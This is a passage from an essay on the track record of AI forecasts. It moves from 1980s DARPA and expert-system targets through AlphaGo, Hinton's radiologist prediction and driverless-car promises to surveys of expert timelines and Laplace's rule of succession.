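| Road | 80 km/h by 1990 | 20 km/h at most, in 1987 |
| Open country | 5 km/h in 1987 | 3.5–5 km/h in 1987–88 |
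| Open country | 10 km/h by 1989 | Not reached |

This was still remarkable progress. A few years earlier, Hans Moravec, who in the same decade predicted that human-level robots would be common by about 2038, had built a cart that took about five hours to cross 30 metres. But the new vehicle drove only in daylight and dry weather, and the team chose cross-country routes that had no obstacles too small for it to detect. Even so, it completed only about three quarters of its runs. A person in a pickup truck drove the same course at 10 km/h.

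In 1991 a different system, ALVINN, exceeded 80 km/h and so reached the road speed planned for 1990. ALVINN, from Carnegie Mellon University, was a small neural network that learned to steer from examples of a person driving. DARPA's plan had instead called for an expert system with about 6,500 rules for navigation and a vision system running at 10 to 100 billion instructions per second. When the vehicle project ended in 1989, the available computers ran at about 100 million instructions per second. ALVINN followed roads and could not have carried out the plan's reconnaissance missions, but it reached the planned speed only a year late.

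DARPA came closer to meeting its speech targets than its driving ones. It wanted a system by 1988 that recognised sentences from a 1,000-word vocabulary after adapting to each speaker. That year Carnegie Mellon's Sphinx did this without adapting, and got about 96% of words right on sentences with a restricted grammar. The 1992 target was 10,000 words, from any speaker, with natural grammar. Research systems of about that time could handle larger vocabularies in newspaper sentences read aloud, but they made many mistakes, and the plan hadn't specified an acceptable error rate.

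Understanding text was much harder. The plan called for a program that could pick out the key events in military messages and retrieve them with at least 95% accuracy. In DARPA's own contests in the early 1990s, the best programs found little more than half of the information the judges were looking for.

### Expert systems

Both governments had built their plans around expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's knowledge in the form of if–then rules. An engineer interviews the specialist and writes rules such as "if the boiler is above a certain temperature, the operator should turn it down." A separate inference program selects the rules that apply to each case. DENDRAL had already succeeded with such rules in chemistry, and in principle the same inference program could be used for medicine or oil drilling by changing the rules.

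The best commercial evidence was R1, also called XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon designed for the Digital Equipment Corporation. Digital's customers ordered computers in thousands of combinations, and XCON checked that the parts in each order were compatible and worked out how they fitted together. The company estimated that XCON saved it tens of millions of dollars a year. Many firms had experts whose knowledge was scarce and expensive, so it was reasonable to expect similar systems to spread widely.

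The rules turned out to need constant attention. By 1987 XCON had more than 6,000 of them, and Digital's staff had to change about half every year as the products changed. DARPA had already identified getting the knowledge out of experts and into a usable form as the slowest part of building a system. Its plan nevertheless aimed to go from an average of 2,000 rules to 30,000. A new rule may conflict with any of the existing ones. The number of pairs among *n* rules is

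*n*(*n* − 1)/2

which is about 2 million for 2,000 rules and 450 million for 30,000. Most pairs have nothing to do with each other, and good engineers group their rules to limit the damage, but fifteen times as many rules can still mean far more than fifteen times as much checking. Expert systems were also useless outside their subject, and could not tell when they had left it.

### Cyc

Douglas Lenat, a former Stanford AI researcher, thought these programs failed so badly because they lacked common sense. He gave the example of a skin disease program that was given a description of his rusty car and diagnosed measles. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write down the everyday knowledge that people take for granted, such as the fact that nobody can be in two places at once. He worked on it at a Texas research consortium that American computer companies had set up largely in response to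 the Japanese challenge. His plan came close to the universal encyclopedia that Bar-Hillel had dismissed as a fantasy.

In 1986 Lenat and two colleagues presented Cyc as a project for the coming decade. Lenat estimated that it would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years of work. He expected that by the mid-1990s Cyc would know enough to learn mostly by reading, so people would no longer have to enter everything by hand.

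In 1995 Lenat reported that his team had written about a million common-sense statements in roughly a hundred person-years. Those statements may have been simpler than the rules he had in mind in 1986, but he had evidently met his target for size with less labour than he had planned for. Cyc still could not learn on its own, however, and when the Stanford computer scientist Vaughan Pratt visited in 1994 with a list of simple questions, it struggled to answer them. The target measured the amount of work done, and nobody knew how much would be enough. Lenat kept working on Cyc until his death in 2023. By then it contained tens of millions of statements, and language models had learned much of the same knowledge from text.

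### The warnings of 1984

Some researchers feared a collapse while funding was still growing. At the American Association for Artificial Intelligence's conference in August 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale, who later misjudged Deep Blue, chaired a discussion about excessive expectations. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), the transcript of that discussion, records his worst case for five years later, in which Strategic Computing collapses because the vehicles "fail to roll", the Fifth Generation goes nowhere, every start-up fails and large companies lose interest. Funding for AI dries up, and researchers hurriedly rename their projects. McDermott said some people were already calling this the "AI Winter".

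He did not think this, or even a milder version of it, was very likely. Roger Schank, also of Yale, was gloomier and told a former student that he thought doomsday was coming. He argued that companies were setting up AI groups with staff who had little training in the subject, and that when those groups disappointed, the companies' presidents would complain to senior people at the Pentagon. Ten years earlier, when a colleague warned him that he was promising too much, Schank had replied that he could do it all in ten years. He now admitted that he might not manage it in fifty years.

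B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University expected an "AI dusk" rather than a winter. He criticised the belief that simple designs would become powerful if people just ran them faster and gave them 30,000 rules or 50,000 units of knowledge. DARPA's plan also had a goal of 30,000 rules. When an audience member asked for working expert systems other than R1, John McDermott named several but did not know how much money they saved.

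McDermott and DARPA's Ron Ohlander were the optimists on the panel. McDermott argued that customers whose hopes were too high would become better informed instead of withdrawing their support. Ohlander expected some companies to fail but government funding to continue. When another questioner reminded him that DARPA had cut back its speech research in the 1970s, he put the chance of a similar cut at "nil".

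Three years later the market for Lisp machines, computers designed for AI programming, collapsed as cheaper general-purpose workstations caught up. An archived encyclopedia article, *AI winter*, dates the cancellation of new AI spending under Strategic Computing to 1988. Many of the AI start-ups failed or gave up their original business. The article attributes the warning at the 1984 meeting to Schank and Marvin Minsky, but Minsky was not on the panel.

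Drew McDermott's worst case did not quite happen. DARPA's vehicle had moved, though slowly, and the Japanese government funded the Fifth Generation to the end. A milder version came within the five years he had allowed, so his description was more accurate than his estimate of its probability. Schank's pessimistic forecast was more accurate, although he gave no date. His subject was easier to predict than machine intelligence, since he could see what the companies expected and how little their new AI groups knew. The renaming had already begun, as a man from a large company told the panel that his group was trying to drop the term "AI".

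## Go, radiologists and driverless cars

Forecasters in the 1980s mostly promised too much, but many people who knew the board game Go underestimated how quickly computers would master it. In July 1997, eleven weeks after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, Johnson (1997) reported in *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* that amateurs with about a year's experience could still beat the best Go programs. The astrophysicist Piet Hut told him, "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go". A Taiwanese foundation was offering $1.4 million for a program that could beat a human champion by 2000, and Go programmers hoped the deadline would be extended by another century or two.

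Hut's "may" leaves room for an earlier date, so his remark is a weaker prediction than it sounds. But it matched the mood of the article. In a 2016 piece, which Deccan Herald reprinted, the reporter described the earlier article as being about why humans would long remain the champions.

### Why Go looked so hard

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. A player has about 200 possible moves per turn on average, compared with 35 in chess. Looking four moves ahead means examining about 1.6 billion positions in Go and 1.5 million in chess. Johnson calculated that a Go computer as fast as Deep Blue would need a year and a half to choose one move, even after discarding most of the possibilities.

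Go positions are also hard to judge. A chess program can roughly estimate who is ahead by adding up the pieces. In Go all the stones are alike, and a single move can turn one player's large territory into the other's. David Fotland, who wrote one of the strongest programs, called brute-force searching "completely and utterly worthless for Go". He had instead given his program about 1,100 patterns and 200 strategic ideas, which narrowed the choice to between five and ten moves. Progress with this approach was slow, as it was with expert systems, because somebody had to write the knowledge down.

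In 2006 the French programmer Rémi Coulom developed Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a position by playing many partly random games from it to the end and counting who wins, rather than by using a formula. In 2014 his Go program Crazy Stone beat a leading Japanese professional, though only with a head start of four stones. When a reporter asked how long it would take a machine to win without a head start, Coulom answered "maybe ten years", adding that he did not like to make predictions.

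It took two years. In October 2015, AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) wrote in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* that people had thought this feat was "at least a decade away". AlphaGo then played Lee Sedol of South Korea, the best player of the previous decade, in Seoul from 9 to 15 March 2016. It won 4–1, losing only the fourth game, according to Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016). Lee was no longer ranked first in the world, so a strict reader could date the milestone to May 2017, when AlphaGo beat the top-ranked Ke Jie 3–0.

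### What the forecasters left out

Hut and Coulom were both too pessimistic by a factor of about five, since the wait was 19 years instead of 100 and two instead of ten. Neither had allowed for a program that learned to judge positions from examples. DeepMind built one in three steps:

1. The team trained a "policy network" on 30 million positions from games on an online server. In positions it had not seen, it picked the human expert's move 57% of the time. The best earlier result from another group was 44.4%.
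2. The network played against earlier versions of itself, and the training made winning moves more likely. The improved network beat the original in more than 80% of their games.
3. The team trained a "value network" to look at a position and predict the winner. It learned from 30 million positions, each from a different game of self-play.

The third step failed at first. When the researchers trained the network on whole human games, it memorised the results, because consecutive positions differed by just one stone and had the same winner. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the games it had seen and 0.37 on new ones. Taking only one position from each game changed these errors to 0.226 and 0.234.

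During a match, AlphaGo combined these networks with Coulom's kind of search. At each point in the search it followed the move with the highest value of

*Q* + *c* × *P*/(1 + *N*)

where *Q* is the move's average result so far, *P* is the probability that the policy network gives it, *N* is the number of times the search has tried it and *c* is a constant. Take *c* as 1. A likely move with *P* = 0.30 that the search has already tried 59 times gets a bonus of 0.005. An unlikely one with *P* = 0.06 and only three tries gets 0.015, so the search will try it next unless the first move's average result is better by more than 0.01. On reaching a new position, AlphaGo averaged the value network's judgement with the result of one quick simulated game.

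The policy network dealt with the number of possible moves and the value network with judging positions, the two difficulties that had made Go look impossible in 1997. AlphaGo also benefited from more hardware. Silver and colleagues describe a distributed version that used 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics chips, while Crazy Stone had competed on a 64-core machine. Money helped make this possible, and in 2014 it was hard to predict that a rich company would spend so much on a board game.

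One earlier forecast got the date right. Feng-Hsiung Hsu, the chief engineer of Deep Blue, said in 2007 that a machine could beat the best Go players in about ten years. But he expected it to search as Deep Blue had, and he doubted that Monte Carlo methods would play a significant part.

### Hinton's advice about radiologists

Later in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, who has since won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. The New Republic also quotes him as saying "It might be 10 years", a qualification that retellings often omit. His deadlines were therefore 2021 and 2026. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that nobody on stage objected and that he himself found the argument compelling.

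Gans separates Hinton's prediction about what AI could do from his advice, which also depended on what hospitals, regulators and patients would do. Of these, Hinton was an expert only on what AI could do.

AI matched radiologists early at detecting single findings, at least in tests. In 2017 a Stanford team reported that its network, CheXNet, detected pneumonia on chest X-rays better than the average of four radiologists. The radiologists saw one view of the chest and no medical history, which is less information than they would have in a hospital. By 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology, according to Dark Daily's *Radiologist Vacancies Remain High, Despite AI Advancements*. Clearance doesn't mean that a model outperforms a radiologist, and most of these models look for one condition in one type of image. The writer Deena Mousa, whom Gans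 quotes, points out that a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of models to cover even a modest part of a day's work.

The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI. The AI software marked suspicious areas and sent most scans to one radiologist and the riskiest to two. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for ordinary screening, and required 44% fewer readings. A radiologist still read every scan, so the trial shows that AI and radiologists work well together but didn't test whether AI is better alone.

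General-purpose models could in principle replace the collection of narrow tools. In September 2025, researchers gave 50 difficult cases to radiologists and to several such models. The radiologists got 83% right and the best model, GPT-5, got 30%. Two months later Gemini 3 Pro scored 51% on the same cases, better than trainee radiologists had done. Companies have released much stronger models since, so these scores probably understate what AI can do now.

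In a 2024 survey by the American College of Radiology, 70% of radiologists had a positive view of the tools, but only 46% said the tools' overall accuracy met expectations, according to Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists. Reality is far more complicated* (2026).

### More radiologists, and still too few

The advice has turned out much worse than the prediction. An economist quoted in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) says the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, 9% more than the year before. In May 2026 a recruiting company counted 7,469 open jobs, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. The Mayo Clinic has increased its radiology staff by 55% since 2016, to 400, according to Radiology Business'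 *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

Training has also expanded. American hospitals offered 1,241 places in diagnostic radiology in 2026, 31 more than in 2025, and filled 97.6% of them, according to Synthesis Health's *AI Helps Radiology. Does It Help Radiologists?* (2026), a post from a company that sells radiology software. Training a radiologist takes five or six years, so doctors who started in 2016, against Hinton's advice, would have qualified when the shortage was already severe. The New Republic's writer, a doctor in training, knows at least a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions.

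Law and insurance explain part of this. Medicare and Medicaid, the main American public health insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor does the final reading. Another reason is that interpreting images takes up only about a third of a radiologist's time, according to Gans. The rest goes on supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. The number of cases also rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. If AI took over all the interpretation and the other work grew in line with the number of cases, radiologists would have

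1.25 × ⅔ ≈ 0.83

times as much work as in 2018. Even complete success at the task Hinton had in mind would thus have removed only about a sixth of the work, which is hardly a reason to stop training people.

In May 2025, Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He now expects AI and radiologists to interpret most images together. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* quotes him as saying that AI makes radiologists "a whole lot more efficient in addition to improving accuracy".

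The correction is a reasonable defense of the prediction, since doing "better than radiologists" could well refer to reading scans. But if he was speaking only about image analysis in 2016, he had no good grounds to advise hospitals to stop training people whose job includes so much else.

### Promises about driverless cars

The heads of car and technology companies also made confident predictions in these years, and theirs were about their own products:

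| Who and when | Promise | By the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, September 2012 | Ordinary people will experience self-driving cars within five years | Selected residents of the Phoenix area were getting rides, with an employee at the wheel |
| Mark Fields, Ford, August 2016 | A ride service in 2021 using cars without steering wheels or pedals | Ford had no such service, and it gave up its driverless-car venture in 2022 |
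| Elon Musk, Tesla, April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla had none |

Brin's forecast was the closest. Google's project became Waymo, which opened a driverless service to the public in the Phoenix suburbs in October 2020, three years after his deadline. Musk made his forecast at an event for investors, who would have been less happy with a distant date. Tesla gave its first paid robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat.

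As of October 2026, paid driverless rides are routine in several American cities but still a tiny share of travel. Waymo reported giving more than 400,000 a week early this year. Uber handled more than 600 times as many rides and deliveries worldwide in mid-2025. Waymo served five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026. Its main American competitor, Amazon's Zoox, covers much smaller areas. In China, Baidu's service was giving about 250,000 driverless rides a week by late 2025.

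The cars also need help from people. When a power cut darkened San Francisco's traffic lights on 20 December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped and blocked junctions. Waymo said its cars can treat a dark signal as a stop sign but sometimes send staff a request for confirmation. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the requests came in faster than staff could answer them. Waymo also pays gig workers about $20 for tasks such as closing a door a passenger left open.

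### Rodney Brooks marks his own predictions

Rodney Brooks is a roboticist who used to run MIT's AI laboratory and has founded several robot companies. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions about driverless cars, AI and space travel, partly in response to what he saw as hype. He promised to review them every year until 2050, when he will be 95 (Brooks, 2026, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*).

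Most of his predictions have a year labeled NET, for "no earlier than". A few have a BY date, the year by which he expects the event, and others are labeled NIML, "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050. He has kept the original wording and dates in his tables, so anyone can compare them with what happened.

In January 2026, Brooks wrote that his predictions had "held up pretty well", though he had been a little too optimistic overall. His mid-year review, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), marked seven more, including some with dates as late as 2028, and left 19 open. One of the seven was that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. He thinks this prediction is safe because Waymo would have to expand from about ten cities to fifty in 2027 alone.

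Brooks did much better than the company heads. His prediction that driverless taxis would not reach ten major American cities before 2025 looks very good, since Waymo was in five that year. But a NET ("no earlier than") prediction is easy to get right, because it fails only if something happens early. A forecaster who had written "NET 2019" beside every entry would have had a nearly perfect score. Only one of Brooks's 18 predictions about cars has a BY date. He now calls his dates for people on Mars, NET 2032 and NET 2036, wildly optimistic, but still expects to mark both "not wrong". One of his few BY predictions, that there would be more than one suborbital tourist flight a week by 2026, has failed.

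Another objection is that Brooks judges his own predictions, as Kurzweil did. In 2018 he predicted that no driverless taxi service would take passengers between arbitrary places in a major American city before 2032, even within a limited area. Most of Waymo's customers would say that Waymo already does this. Brooks replies that the promise was that cars would drive themselves, whereas Waymo's rely on people behind the scenes, and he wants to count predictions like this one as accurate. For his prediction about fifty cities, however, he agreed to count services with remote helpers. He was open about relaxing the rule, but doing so there couldn't lower his score.

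His marking of a prediction about AI is harder to defend. He expected a "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" to emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts large language models as fulfilling this, though he admits he was lucky with the date. But language models are deep learning, and he explains in the same scorecard that they are built from deep learning networks with many more layers. An independent judge would probably have left that prediction open. Nobody seems to have marked the whole list independently, and someone should, because few other long lists of AI predictions have clear dates.

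### How the errors compare

The Go forecasters expected computers to win later than they did, while Hinton's advice assumed far too early a date for AI to replace radiologists. Brin was right about the kind of service but expected it too soon. No single correction would have improved all of these forecasts. Multiplying every wait by four, as Simon's chess forecast might have suggested, would have put driverless rides for the public in 2032 and computer victory at Go in 2397.

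The difference probably has a lot to do with how easily a system can practise and how much harm its failures do. Deep learning had changed the outlook for all three forecasts by 2016, but a better network was nearly enough only in Go. AlphaGo could play millions of games against itself, the rules determined who had won, and a lost game hurt nobody. Beating Lee Sedol completed the task. A driverless car has to cope with power cuts and doors left open on crowded streets, and a missed tumour can kill a patient.

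## What collections and surveys of predictions show

Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists is famous because it turned out so badly; hospitals did not need far fewer radiologists by 2021. Feng-Hsiung Hsu got the date for Go about right, but his forecast is much less well known. The famous cases are therefore a selected sample, which can illustrate how forecasts go wrong but not how often they do. Estimating how often requires a collection of predictions that were not chosen by their outcomes.

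The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions can't provide a failure rate because it excludes predictions that came true, such as Kurzweil's 1990 chess forecast. It also treats some looser remarks as predictions. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2016 that one of Facebook's goals for the next five to ten years was to get beyond human level at vision, hearing, language and general cognition, and the archive lists this as falsified. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, said that AI could probably automate any mental task that takes a person less than a second "either now or in the near future", and the archive added a deadline of 2021.

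### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala's collection is much closer to an unselected sample. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute, a research group that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, systematically searched the literature for predictions made since 1950 and found 95 that gave a date for human-level AI. The collection still covers only people who chose to publish a forecast, and Michie's 1972 poll suggests that researchers who respond to a poll are more cautious.

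To compare the 95 predictions, Armstrong reduced each to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, so Kurzweil's 1990 range of 2020 to 2070 for the Turing test would become 2045. If a forecaster gave a year with a 50% chance, Armstrong used that year, and for a group of experts he used the median expert's date. Some forecasters gave a date only for a partial AI or a superintelligent one. Armstrong did not adjust those dates because the two kinds were about equally common.

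He had to judge from the context whether writers who used phrases such as "within thirty years" meant a deadline or a range. For "within forty years", the deadline is 40 years ahead, but the midpoint of the range is only 20.

The dates varied widely. Gaps of fifty years between predictions were common, and seven of the dates were beyond 2100. There was more of a pattern in how far ahead people looked, with 34 of the 95 predictions putting human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. Armstrong and Sotala describe a popular explanation, that twenty years is soon enough to make a researcher's work seem relevant but too far off for anyone to prove the forecast wrong during the researcher's career.

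Fifteen of the predictions had already failed by 2012, and they showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala took this as a hint that newer predictions suffer from the same errors. However, the resemblance shows only that recent forecasters placed AI about as far ahead as their predecessors had. Every prediction whose date had passed by 2012 was wrong because nobody had built a human-level AI, but the newer predictions may still prove right. For example, someone who said "twenty years" in 2009 chose 2029, the same date as Kurzweil.

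Armstrong and Sotala had reasons to expect poor forecasts from experts even before looking at the predicted dates. Research on expert judgement suggests that people get good at tasks they repeat often, with quick feedback on their mistakes. Weather forecasters can check a forecast the next day, but someone who predicts human-level AI may never find out whether they were right.

They also distinguish progress through "grind" (hard work and money) from progress that needs a new insight. People can estimate grind fairly well. Video games, for example, often come out late, but rarely absurdly late. Mathematicians, by contrast, seldom try to predict when somebody will prove a famous conjecture. Forecasters who extrapolate directly from computer speed to AI assume that the whole problem is grind, so their forecasts work only if they can show that no new ideas are needed.

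### Do people expect AI just in time for themselves?

In 1993 Pattie Maes of MIT listed colleagues who had publicly predicted that people would copy their minds into computers. She found that each had chosen a date close to their seventieth birthday. In 2007 Kevin Kelly, an editor at Wired, turned this into the "Maes–Garreau law", named after her and the writer Joel Garreau. According to the law, favourable predictions about technology mostly fall around the latest date when the forecaster could still be alive to benefit.

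Kurzweil fits the law rather well. He was born in 1948, and an American man of his age in 1999 could expect to live to about 78, or until 2026. His predicted date for the Turing test, 2029, is only three years later.

The predictions show no sign of clustering around the forecaster's expected death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of them, and only 12 of those (22%) fell within five years of the expected death. If the dates were spread evenly over fifty years, an eleven-year window would contain the same share.

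The test is fairly strict, though. It would miss a 30-year-old who confidently expected AI to arrive when they were 50. It also includes people with no particular hopes for AI, whereas Maes's colleagues were looking forward to escaping death. For a forecaster in their late fifties, "in twenty years" and "just within my lifetime" are nearly the same date, so it's hard to tell which habit produced a prediction.

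### The misread column

Armstrong and Sotala's most damaging claim, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, rested on a misread spreadsheet column. They compared what they took to be 62 predictions by experts with 33 by non-experts, and found that 34% of the experts' predictions and 39% of the non-experts' were in the 16–25-year range. Armstrong and colleagues repeated the claim in 2014.

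Katja Grace of AI Impacts noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column recording who was an expert. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016), she traces the mistake to a column on how each forecaster arrived at a date. One label in that column was "expert authority", which seems to have meant either an expert relying on intuition or a non-expert relying on experts. Exactly 62 predictions had this label. Sotala suggested that he and Armstrong must have taken it to mean that the forecaster was an expert, and both accepted that the finding was an error.

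An AI researcher who gave reasons for a date could therefore count as a non-expert, while a journalist who relied on researchers could count as an expert. Brad Darrach, who wrote the Life article that Minsky disowned, was among the "experts", and Kevin Warwick, the professor who announced Eugene Goostman's success, was among the "non-experts". Kurzweil, Good, Moravec and Brooks were in both groups, because the database contained several predictions by each.

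Armstrong then counted again, using AI Impacts' division of the forecasters by occupation:

| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups clearly differ, and people who work on AGI are the most optimistic. We can't infer from this who is right, because someone who thinks AGI is near is more likely to make a career of it, so the optimism may have come before the expertise. Armstrong also calls the data "incredibly sparse".

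The clustering remains, but it is weaker. AI researchers placed 77% of their predictions within 75 years. If those had been spread evenly, about 15% of all the researchers' predictions would have fallen between 10 and 25 years ahead, but 27% did. The predictions of the "others" hardly cluster at all. Forecasters still disagree widely, and the result about lifespans still holds, since neither finding depends on who counts as an expert.

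The claim that expertise makes no difference does not hold. But the new shares are not evidence that expertise helps, because they compare people's predictions, not the accuracy of those predictions.

### Forecasts that have come due

To compare accuracy, we need forecasts about smaller events, preferably with probabilities. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, machine-learning researchers estimated when AI would be able to do each of 32 narrower tasks, such as transcribing speech as well as a person and writing good Python code. Each researcher answered a random selection of the questions.

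Levermore (2023) scored the researchers' median forecasts in March 2023. By his count, they had expected AI to reach nine of these milestones by then, and it had reached ten. Their Brier score was 0.21, where lower is better. The score worsened to 0.26 when he made every predicted wait 1.5 times as long, and to 0.29 when he shortened every wait by the same factor. The researchers had evidently judged the pace of the first seven years about right.

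The researchers were less good at predicting which tasks would be achieved. Someone who gave all 32 tasks the same 30% chance would have scored about 0.215 if ten were achieved, almost as good as the researchers' score.

In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, Levermore calls his judgements "somewhat subjective", and the score rose from 0.19 to 0.21 when he revised two of them. A commenter who had been working on a similar project also found the experts well calibrated but questioned three milestones. For two of these, sorting very long lists and writing Python, the survey had required a certain type of neural network, and AI had done the tasks with other methods. If all three count as misses, AI reached seven milestones instead of the expected nine, and the researchers were slightly too optimistic.

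Many forecasts since then have underestimated the speed of progress. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that researchers surveyed in 2019 expected many milestones sooner than their colleagues had in 2016. A 2022 forecasting tournament included AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually accurate record in such contests. Both groups gave an AI less than a 10% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and the superforecasters gave the lower estimate. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a system that had reached that standard. Both groups of forecasters also underestimated how quickly scores would rise on MATH and MMLU, two widely used tests of mathematics and general knowledge.

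The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran that tournament, has since surveyed forecasters about longer pieces of work for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. They predicted the length of software task, measured in hours of expert human effort, that an AI would complete 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April 2026. For the end of the year, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. The median expert gave an even chance of reaching eight hours by 2030, and the median member of the public by 2037. The superforecasters were more optimistic than the experts this time, with a median date of 2028.

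The experts' two answers imply very different rates of progress. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in about eight months means doubling every seven months. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours in 2030 means doubling roughly every three years. Progress might slow down, and medians from two questions needn't describe any one person's view. But since the implied slowdown starts just after the first deadline, the experts seem to have noticed the trend without fully expecting it to continue.

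Selection affects these checks too. If somebody predicted in 2022 that AI would do a task in 2040, and AI can do it now, we already know the prediction was too slow. But if AI won't manage the task until 2060, we can't be sure the prediction was wrong until 2040. The errors we find by checking distant forecasts early will therefore mostly be predictions that were too slow. The bias is reversed for human-level AI, because until it arrives we can only mark a forecast wrong if its date has passed. This problem doesn't affect the olympiad question, which had a fixed deadline, or Levermore's score, which includes the milestones that AI had not reached.

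### A date that keeps moving closer

A 2023 survey gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. It was the third of four surveys, all led by Grace, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

Some respondents name the years by which they expect a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of success, and others give the chance of success by three dates. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains how analysts turn these answers into a single date. They fit a curve to each person's three answers, average the curves, and find the year in which the average reaches 50%. That year may not match any respondent's forecast. If half the respondents were certain of 2030 and the other half of 2100, the average would stay at 50% for seventy years.

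The latest answers date from December 2024, but AI Impacts didn't publish them until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article from a Hungarian business site, gives the whole series:

| Survey | Year with an even chance | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

The forecast date moved 19 years closer in eight years. The biggest change came between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. If forecasters make full use of their evidence, the direction of their next revision should be unpredictable. Three revisions in the same direction are not many, but they suggest that researchers underestimated the pace of AI progress and then partly corrected their forecasts.

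The latest date is 18 years ahead, inside Armstrong and Sotala's 16–25-year range, so it could reflect the old habit of predicting AI in about twenty years. But the date moved earlier between the first survey and the last. If researchers had always said "twenty years", it would have moved later, from 2036 to 2044.

The wording of the question matters more than the year of the survey. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 about the full automation of all occupations instead of all tasks, the date with an even chance was 2098, 56 years later than the 2042 date for tasks. This gap makes little sense, because an occupation consists of tasks, and machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation as well. The researchers can't fully explain it. The occupation date has also been falling quickly, from 2164 in the 2022 survey and 2116 in the 2023 one.

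*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists such framing effects among the well-documented weaknesses of expert surveys and cautions that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field. Experts can also disagree widely. In a 2025 survey cited in the review, a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem (one of a famous set of hard mathematics problems) by 2040, while another quarter gave it only a 30% chance.

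For the 2024 survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading conferences and journals in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 people remained after the analysts removed those invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less there. These researchers know more than most about what is coming, but they also have more reason to exaggerate it. The answers are also almost two years old, which is a long time given that the forecast moved by five years between the last two surveys.

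### What seventy years of failure imply

All 15 of the failed predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's collection failed for the same reason, which is that human-level AI had not arrived. It therefore makes more sense to count the years without success than to treat the predictions as 15 separate pieces of evidence. Researchers have been trying to build such a machine since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, so they have failed for seventy years.

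The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how to turn a record like this into a probability. Suppose that every year has the same unknown chance of success, *p*, and that before we look at the record all values of *p* from 0 to 1 are equally likely. The probability of *n* failures in a row is then the average of (1 − *p*)ⁿ over all those values:

∫₀¹ (1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = 1/(*n* + 1)

To get the probability of *m* further failures after the first *n*, divide the probability of *n* + *m* failures by the probability of *n*:

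(*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1)

For *n* = 70 and *m* = 3, this is 71/74, so the probability of success within the next three years is 3/74, or about 4%.

The assumptions are rough. Before the first attempt, the rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year, which is higher than even the Dartmouth organisers would have estimated. After seventy failures, that assumption has little effect on the result, but the starting date still matters. Someone who thinks serious attempts began in 2012, when deep neural networks started to win image-recognition contests, would count only 14 failures and get 3/18, or about 17%.

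The chance is also unlikely to be the same every year. A few dozen people worked on AI in the late 1950s, with computers far weaker than a modern phone. If we count attempts by work done rather than by year, and the total work done doubles every three years, then the next three years will contain as many attempts as all of history so far. The same rule then gives about 50%. That figure is no more trustworthy than 4%, but the difference shows how much the estimate depends on what counts as an attempt.

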